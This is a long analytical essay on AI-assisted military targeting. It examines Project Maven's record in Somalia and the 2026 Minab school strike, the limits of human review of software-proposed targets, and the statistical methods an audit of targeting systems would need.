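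The rules for strikes also changed, which is the larger difficulty. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that commanders then no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation, they could now attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, whereas before the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

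The number of strikes had also begun to rise before Maven reached Baledogle. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, which ended only weeks after Maven arrived. That was more than triple the number in the previous year.

The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the old rules with nine months under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would hold the rules roughly constant, but would leave fewer strikes to compare. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not would be better still, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to the investigation itself, this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample.

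Adjusting for the number of strikes could also hide part of Maven's effect, because one purpose of the program is to find more targets faster. If it produced some of the extra strikes, it contributed to the deaths in them, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. Maven may also have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. The data are consistent with both possibilities, but they do support Shabibi's narrower point that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven made targeting more accurate. A spokesperson for Palantir, the company that now runs much of the system, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Pentagon could test that claim by releasing a list of the strikes in which Maven played a part.

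### The school in Minab

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven did much more than detect objects. Google, its first technology partner, had left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir had replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. It is a *decision support system*, software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the final decision to a person. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

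One of the targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Nobody disputes that the building was a working school. A UN fact-finding mission found that two US cruise missiles hit it on the first day of the war and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other death counts go as high as 182, the figure Iranian state media gave, and Just Security wrote that there were three missiles.

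The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had had an online presence for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used that listing to create the coordinates for the strike.

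The missiles seem to have hit the building the officers chose, but the officers were wrong about what it was. By contrast, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had the wrong location for its intended target. An object detector that labelled the school "building" would have been correct in both 2012 and 2026, so it would not have caught the officers' mistake.

### A record that had expired

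While the navy used the building, its military use determined its legal status, and the DIA's record of that use was accurate. After the site became a school, the record showed only its past use, which the officers treated as a proxy for present use. The legal definition requires judging an object "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a fact from 2012 cannot by itself make a building a target in 2026.

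Proxies of this kind become less accurate with age. Suppose 1% of the military sites on a list pass into civilian use each year. If nobody updates it, a list that was entirely correct when compiled will be 99% correct after one year and about 90% correct after ten. An army that attacked 1,000 sites from the ten-year-old list should expect about 96 to be civilian. Nobody has published the real rate for Iran, but old records are common. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

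In 2019 an analyst noticed the change in Minab and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating that database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

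The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the separation was complete, and should have shown the fence and the sports field. The label would then have been more out of date than the imagery. A reviewer who started from the label "naval base" may have mistaken the school for part of the base.

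The analyst's note never reached the commanders, but other warnings did. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence. According to CNN's three sources, senior officers bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The commanders could also have requested a separate check on the underlying intelligence, known as target vetting, but it remains unclear whether anyone did. With time to check only some of 1,000 targets, a commander would have done well to start with the oldest records, which the alerts had already flagged.

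Just Security judged that the military had probably failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It thought a war-crimes case was unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. CNN's report, published after Just Security's analysis, makes the officers' ignorance harder to excuse, although a warning that a record is old does not reveal that the building is full of children.

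### People or software?

The earliest reports mostly suggested that software was not at fault. On 11 March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported the same day that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and Just Security noted that officials thought this unlikely. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former officials told him that the compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. He argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

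EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a different account, which Bloomberg published in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. In that account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much, and the military's specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

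The two accounts conflict less than Albergotti's headline suggests. People created the false label and failed to correct it, as his sources said, and Maven apparently carried it into a list of recommendations. Albergotti may be right that software would have found the school if somebody had set it to look for schools, but software that takes "naval base" as an input would not normally check it. The recommendation therefore added no evidence that the building was military. An officer who saw both the record and the recommendation could easily have mistaken one source for two, as with Ahmad Zaidan's watch-list number and his SKYNET score. Just Security had warned in the spring that software might lend the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

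Bloomberg's sources were better placed than Albergotti's to know what the review had found, but they too were anonymous. Reports also differ about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was then part of the Maven Smart System. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but did not directly create targets.

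The school might have been attacked even without Maven, because officers working by hand from the same database could have chosen it. They would have needed hours to make lists that Maven produced in minutes, and would probably have attacked fewer sites on the first day. The delay might have given somebody time to look at a recent image, or only postponed the strike.

### The review that nobody ordered

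Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty researcher, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. After a strike, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's CNN report from July 2026, found that the military finished the first two stages for that strike within a week. Those stages indicated that the United States was responsible, but by early July nobody had ordered the third.

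Cohen's sources called the lack of a third-stage assessment unprecedented for such a notable strike. They attributed it to "damage control", because a third-stage assessment the year before had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the DIA's director had later lost his job. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at once, but one of the sources said they could have. The official's explanation is less persuasive because the investigation did not serve the same purpose. According to the sources, Central Command restricted the investigation's findings to a handful of officers, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

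The official position has barely changed since the spring. Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that US forces hit the school, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version of the full report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a Defense Department official told Cohen that the investigation was "ongoing", and Trump doubted that there could be a conclusive report. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had not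 yet released its findings.

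## Can a human reviewer catch the false positives?

The staff who reviewed the Minab school did not correct the record, but human review is still the usual answer to worries about targeting software. Wolf notes that Israel gave this answer to press reports about its systems. If reviewers caught every wrong proposal, the software's errors would waste their time but not kill anyone.

### How good would a reviewer have to be?

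A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of false positives that the reviewer rejects. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 are targets, and the reviewer accepts 95 of those 100. The table shows how many of the 900 false positives the reviewer also accepts at different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Targets accepted | Non-targets accepted | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
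| 0% | 95 | 900 | 10% |
| 50% | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 9 | 91% |

Even though this reviewer catches half of the mistakes, five in six of the people he approves are not targets. To reach a precision of 95%, he could let through only five of the 900 false positives.

Write *p* for the precision of the flags before review, *a* for the share of correct flags that the reviewer accepts, and *d* for his detection rate:

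precision after review = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

A detection rate means little without *a*. A reviewer who rejects every second flag without looking at it has a detection rate of 50%, but also rejects half of the real targets, so precision stays at 10%. Review raises precision only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones.

The accuracy of the reviewed list also depends on the list the reviewer receives. If 90% of the flags were already correct, a reviewer who caught only half of the mistakes would produce a list that was nearly 95% correct. His commanders might credit careful review for accuracy that came mostly from the software.

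Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking only whether Lavender's targets were male. That check catches a false positive only when the person flagged is a woman, so if women made up one in ten of the people wrongly flagged, nine in ten of the errors would get through.

### Why reviewers repeat the software's mistakes

As in the SKYNET example, a reviewer who studies the same data as the software will tend to approve civilians as targets if their records look like a militant's. He is more likely to notice when the software has misread a record, for instance by attaching a militant's phone number to the wrong man.

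Suppose that 300 of the 900 false flags are misreadings and 600 are civilians with suspicious records. The reviewer catches 90% of the misreadings but only 10% of the others, or 37% of the false flags overall, which leaves precision at 14%. A second reviewer who studies the same records and catches the same share of each kind raises precision to only 16%. If the second reviewer instead finds out what each person does for a living, and this exposes 80% of the remaining mistakes, precision rises to 44%.

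Knowing the software's answer makes it harder for a reviewer to judge independently. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants had to identify a terrorist among several people. Nobody working unaided chose person C, but 35% of those told that an AI had picked C chose C too. One of them explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

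In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An army therefore can't assume that analysts who have spent months with a targeting system can judge its accuracy independently.

More vigilance won't help a reviewer who never sees the relevant evidence. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that filters out competing hypotheses and presents a commander with a single "best" target.

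### The West Point experiment

*Automation bias* is relying too heavily on a machine's advice, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting that advice without good reason. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

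The 702 came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults and were limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets. In that earlier study, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the best informed were more balanced.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten real rounds, with part or all of one feature hidden. After answering, they received advice and could change their minds.

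The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. Each of the four advisers could be right or wrong, which made eight treatments. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched their answers to match wrong advice from the AI. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

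| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because the AI was right in about half of the rounds they cover. When it was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These two rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets switched less than half as often as the public.

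Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and write that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their totals suggest that they included other rounds too. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, or roughly 519. The paper reports 516, while counting only contradictions would have left about half as many. The 44% therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. There must be some aversion, because otherwise the cadets would have had to start with the right answer in almost nine rounds out of ten, well above their practice score. But we can't tell how much from the published totals.

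Detection rates inferred from the experiment have the same problem, because a cadet who made the AI's mistake before hearing its advice didn't switch but didn't catch the mistake either. If cadets started out right 77% of the time, as they did in the practice rounds, and then switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time, they rejected about 69% of the AI's wrong identifications. The public rejected about 34%. On the list of 1,000 flags, a detection rate of 69% would give a precision of about 25%. These estimates are rough, and probably generous because the practice rounds had no time limit.

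The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a description, although Kahn and colleagues regard their trust as well calibrated. Officers who hear that a target list is 90% accurate may trust the description too.

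The comparison has other weaknesses:

- The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.
- The two groups did the task three years apart, and public exposure to AI grew in between.
- Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the researchers can't show that military training caused the difference.
- The AI was wrong about half the time. Earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with a system that is consistently accurate, because they stop checking it.

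An aircraft's shape is also much better evidence than the features used in a signature strike. Like a uniform, it shows fairly directly which side the aircraft belongs to, and the participants had a guide to compare it with.

### When soldiers distrust the software

In an experiment closer to real targeting, Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is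 a single study with clear limitations.

These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. They are also hard to reconcile with the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, and Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. But the results measure how willing soldiers are to approve strikes, not how well they detect false positives. If soldiers simply approve fewer strikes, rejecting correct and incorrect proposals at the same rate, the precision of the approved strikes will not change.

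When participants received more detailed information, the gap between the human and the software disappeared. That would be an improvement if the details helped people tell good proposals from bad ones, but if they were only the proxy features behind the software's score, they could make a false flag more convincing.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia, found that software labels, whether correct or incorrect, had no detectable effect on how officer cadets used a simulated gun. Each of the 81 cadets watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers carrying either a weapon or a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software. The cadets apparently trusted their own eyes instead. They could see whether a man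 was aiming a rifle, but someone reviewing phone records can't directly see what a person is doing.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which people followed bad advice from a robot that gave random feedback on their judgements. The feedback reduced their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy, which suggests that people resist bad advice more when it would lead them to kill. This resistance depends on having already made a judgement, which a reviewer who opens a file marked "target" has not done. An army might do better to have reviewers classify the person before they see the software's answer.

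Professional experience seems to help reviewers resist automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that did used online workers, who had no stake in the answers and an incentive to finish quickly. An expert with hundreds of targets to approve in a shift may start to work more like those online workers.

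*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure made people depend more on automation in some experiments and less in others. The West Point experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds combined shorter time limits with less visible aircraft. But more targets do mean less time to review each one. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that identifies 100 targets a year and software that produces 50 a day. If the same team had to review the software's targets around the clock, its time for each would fall from more than three and a half days to less than half an hour.

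### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

When software makes few errors, reviewers are more likely to miss them, because people tend to overlook things they seldom find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport security screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

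*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people could tell targets from other objects just as well when targets were rare, but required more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Wandering attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to it.

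On a good target list, civilians are the rare item. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of false flags when half of the flags are false, and 30% when only 1% are. A test on a half-false sample would then give a detection rate of 93%. At that rate, fewer than one of the ten mistakes on a real list of 1,000 flags would get through, but the true number would be about three. Better software still saves lives in this example, though fewer than the test suggests. On a very bad list, where real targets are rare, the same tendency to miss rare items would lead the reviewer to reject too many flags, which would protect civilians.

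Reading an intelligence file differs from searching a picture, and the effect depends on the feedback people get. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants heard after each attempt whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, the shift reversed, and people began to count more borderline cases as the rare kind. Reviewers who never learn who died might therefore become more alert to civilians. But if their unit records every unidentified dead man as an enemy, they will hear that nearly all their approvals were correct and may come to expect no mistakes.

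The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned their results, but it also made people report more targets that weren't there. The equivalent for a target reviewer would be to catch more civilians wrongly flagged as militants but also to reject more real militants.

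### The crew of the USS Vincennes

People can also introduce errors the machine did not make. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. They use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

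The Vincennes crew created a false positive themselves. A reviewer can do this if allowed to overrule the software when it identifies a civilian, but not if allowed only to reject its proposals. An army could require the software and the reviewer to agree before it attacks. That rule would have prevented the Vincennes from firing on the airliner, but it would also prevent a crew from firing on an attacking fighter jet that they had correctly recognised and the system had mislabelled as civilian.

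## What would an audit have to measure?

If a navy requires its crew and its software to agree before firing, it can judge that rule only by counting both the airliners the rule spares and the attackers it lets through. An audit of a targeting system is the same kind of count, done by people who can check the records against other evidence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that nobody inside or outside Project Maven can say how many of its object identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. Outsiders can't work it out because neither the US Defense Department nor allied militaries publish the necessary details, as Lucy Suchman notes in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* (Issues in Science and Technology).

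Wolf regards measuring false positives as the first precaution to take with targeting software. Without that measurement, an army can't work out how many lives any further precaution would save.

| What went wrong | What an audit would require |
|---|---|
| Officers reportedly widened Lavender's definition of a militant and lowered its threshold | A written definition, and a log of every change to it or to the threshold |
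| Reports gave Lavender's error as 10% without a clear denominator | Precision and the false positive rate, reported separately for the place of use |
| Haymaker's 70% success rate ignored how many people each strike killed | Counts of people as well as strikes |
| Officials recorded unidentified men as enemies | A separate category for "unknown" |
| Investigators mostly examined strikes that drew complaints | A random sample of all cases, including rejected and unflagged ones |
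| Commands judged allegations about their own strikes | Ground truth from people who did not choose the targets |
| Maven's published accuracy figures left out the people who used it | Tests of software and reviewers together |
| The record of the Minab school was years out of date | New tests when conditions change |

### Defining a target before the test

Membership of an armed group can't be measured directly, as height can. Social scientists call such a property a *construct*. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain how to test whether a score measures its intended construct. A score is *reliable* if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. It has *construct validity* to the extent that it captures the construct. A reliable score can still be invalid if, for example, it gives the same high rating every day to a man who isn't a member.

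One example of an unreliable score is a New York teacher's rating, based on his pupils' test results, which rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. Auditors could run a similar check on targeting software by scoring the same people a week apart. If a man's score drops from 90 to 30 because he bought a new SIM card, the software is measuring his phone habits.

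Validity is harder to test. COMPAS, a program used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest. Another model based on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives "a false sense of security". The NSA made a similar comparison when it checked SKYNET's scores against phones it was already watching.

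A better check is whether a score also tracks something it shouldn't. Jacobs and Wallach describe US healthcare software that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black, because Black patients had cost less to treat than others with the same needs. Auditors of a targeting system could compare the scores of known civilians in different jobs. If reporters and rescue workers score far above other civilians, the software is partly detecting their work.

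All of these tests need a written definition of a target. It would have to settle disputed cases, such as an armed group's cooks, its civilian police and its former members. Before the tests, two lawyers could each apply the definition to the same 100 files. If they disagree about 20 of them, the definition is too vague for anyone to measure an error rate of 10%.

Commanders may have good reasons to change the definition or the threshold later. The log should record who made each change, when and why, and auditors should report results separately for each version. Otherwise officers may keep relying on a precision figure measured before the threshold was lowered, as Lavender's users may have done.

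### Which figures to report

The simplest measure of a classifier is *accuracy*, the share of all cases it gets right. Accuracy is nearly worthless when targets are rare. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. Such a model would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. If 1,000 of Pakistan's 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a program that cleared every phone would be 99.998% accurate. SKYNET would score lower, at 99.991%, because it would wrongly flag 4,400 phones and miss 500 couriers.

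The guidebook's alternatives are precision and *recall*, the share of true targets that a classifier finds, which is 100% minus the miss rate. It also warns testers about single scores that combine the two, because such scores weight them equally and commanders seldom do. Neither measure counts the non-targets that a classifier correctly leaves alone, so an audit also needs the false positive rate.

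Precision measured in a test with many targets doesn't apply in a place where targets are rare. Auditors can use the test's false positive rate to calculate precision at the new base rate, as long as the civilians there resemble those in the test.

An audit should report the number of cases in all four cells of the table of outcomes, so that readers can calculate any of these rates. Medical researchers often fail to do this. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that analyzes children's lung sounds, found that many studies had not published enough figures to reconstruct the table.

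For each person killed, auditors should record whether the attacker had targeted that person and whether they were a lawful target. That would separate misidentified civilians from bystanders and show whether a force needs better intelligence or smaller bombs. Auditors should also record strikes in which the intended target was absent.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose auditors run the software on *n* people whom they have verified as non-targets, and it flags none of them. The false positive rate may still be above zero. If it is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which that chance falls to 5%:

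(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators require the same calculation when no patient in a trial has had a given side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The table applies the rule to SKYNET's population of 55 million phones.

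| Verified non-targets, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Phones that could still be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 550,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 55,000 |
| 37,500 | 0.008% | 4,400 |
| 6.3 million | 0.00005% | 26 |

To show that the rate is below the NSA's 0.008%, auditors therefore need to test the software on about 37,500 verified non-targets without a false alarm. If it flags one of them, they need about 59,000. The last row corresponds to a precision of 95% if there are 1,000 couriers and the software finds half of them, but reaching it would mean verifying 6.3 million civilians one by one, which no army could do.

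The rule applies to subgroups too. If a test includes 30 journalists and the software flags none of them, its false positive rate for journalists could still be as high as 10%.

Once the software has scored the whole population, auditors can use a method that takes less work. If it flags 4,900 of 55 million phones, they know before investigating anybody that its false positive rate can't be much above 0.009%, even if every flag is wrong. They can then investigate 300 of the flagged phones, chosen at random. If 30 belong to couriers, precision is probably between 7% and 14%, and the false positive rate is about 0.008%. An army would learn more from these 300 investigations than from 37,500 tests on non-targets. But it has to do them first, by running the software for a trial period in which nobody acts on its flags.

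The miss rate is much harder to measure. If SKYNET missed 500 couriers, only one in 110,000 unflagged phones belonged to a courier, and a random sample of 10,000 would most likely include none. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops a method for such cases that concentrates the checks where they will be most informative and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Auditors might, for example, check one in 20 of the phones just below the threshold and count each courier they find there as 20. Auditors would still have to sample some phones with very low scores, because checks near the threshold would not find the couriers among them.

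### Checking the cases that nobody acted on

Armies rarely investigate people they decided not to attack. Statisticians call the resulting gap in the data the *selective labels problem*, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a student when he helped a lender test software. The lender could check the software's refusals of people whom loan officers had accepted, because it knew whether those people had repaid, but it could not check the software's approvals of people whom the officers had refused, because they had never received a loan.

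Software trained on such records can rank people worse than chance. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to detect blocked heart arteries from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They used only patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive examination. They measured how often each model ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 50% is chance. The models scored 74% to 77% among examined patients. Among unexamined patients, they scored 38% to 48% at predicting deaths and other serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. Unexamined patients have no diagnosis, so the two sets of scores use different outcomes and the size of the drop is uncertain.

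This happened because of how the doctors chose patients. They sent a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the examination only if something else worried them, such as his symptoms or a blood test. Among examined patients, a normal ECG could therefore go with disease, and the models wrongly learned to treat it as a sign of disease. The same could happen in targeting. Suppose an army opens a file on a man with ordinary phone records only when an informant has named him. Many of the men in its files with ordinary records will then be militants, and software trained on those files may learn to treat ordinary phone records as suspicious.

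Auditors can avoid the gap in their own figures by sampling every group at random, including people whom the reviewers rejected and people whom the software never flagged. In this invented example, software scores 10,000 people:

| Group | People | Checked | Targets found | Estimated targets in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and approved | 300 | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| Flagged but rejected | 200 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
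| Never flagged | 9,500 | 950 | 19 | 190 |

The auditors checked one in three of the approved people, so each target they found there stands for three. Each one they found among the unflagged people stands for ten. Precision after review is 80%. The population contains about 470 targets, and the software or the reviewers missed 230 of them, a miss rate of 49%. An auditor who added up the targets without weighting them would get 33%.

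*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops corrections of this type for medical tests. The methods assume that a person's true class does not affect their chance of being checked, once the recorded information is taken into account. Random selection guarantees this. If investigators visit only the sites they can safely reach, the assumption may be false, in which case weighting won't correct the result.

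Checking unflagged cases can also change where an army thinks its mistakes are. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of an AI model's labels for LinkedIn records. In the first 350 records, human readers found 62 cases the model had missed and 8 it had wrongly included. An audit of only the included records would have overlooked the 62 missed cases.

### Who decides what the right answer was?

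If the analysts who chose a target also decide whether they were right, the audit measures only how consistent their judgments are. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a set of guidelines for medical research on bones and joints, offers a partial remedy. It recommends that researchers state whether the people who established the correct diagnosis had seen the software's answer.

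An audit needs more than disclosure of how the correct answers were set. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for infections at the roots of teeth, found that the main reporting guidelines ask researchers to describe how they set the correct answer, but not whether they set it independently of the test. Researchers can comply fully even if their correct answer is a dentist's reading of the same image that the software read. One such reading detected only 27% of the disease found by examining the tissue. Likewise, a military could openly describe its EKIA rule and its error rate would still be meaningless.

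For living people, investigators from outside the targeting chain could receive flagged and unflagged names mixed together, without the scores. They would look for evidence the classifier had not used, such as a man's employer or work schedule. After a strike, the investigators will know who died, but they don't need to know what the targeters believed about each person. Two teams should examine some of the same cases separately, and the audit should report how often they disagree.

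This takes staff, and the US offices best placed to provide them have shrunk. Kane and Chaudhry write that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from about 40 people to nine that year.

### Keeping the unknown dead unknown

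Even good investigators will fail to identify some of the dead. The auditors can then report a range, with one end assuming that every unidentified person was a civilian and the other that every one was a lawful target. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes this as the most basic approach to missing data. Because this approach assumes nothing about the missing cases, the width of the range equals the share of cases that are missing.

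This method produces the range of 12% to 100% for Haymaker's five-month table. Assume that the 19 jackpots were lawful targets and that the 155 dead include them. The other 136 are unknown:

- If none of the 136 were lawful targets, the share is 19 / 155 = 12%.
- If all of them were, the share is 155 / 155 = 100%.

The range spans 88 percentage points because 88% of the dead are unknown. Such ranges are often too wide to be useful, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician Cochran tried them in 1953 and gave them up for this reason. The range is still useful for Haymaker because it shows that the table can't establish whether most of the dead were enemies or civilians.

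Investigation narrows the range. Suppose auditors resolve 86 of the 136 cases and find 50 fighters and 36 civilians. The share of lawful targets must then be between 45% and 77%. They could get a similar range with less than half the work by resolving a random sample of 40 of the 136. If 24 of the 40 were fighters, the share for the whole campaign would probably be between 51% and 77%. Each unresolved case in the sample would widen that range.

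### Testing people and software together

Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the whole process that turns data into a strike, including the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. Software that does well on a fixed set of images may do worse when officers have seconds to judge each proposal. Kane and Chaudhry want experiments that measure how closely operators examine proposals at the speed of a real campaign.

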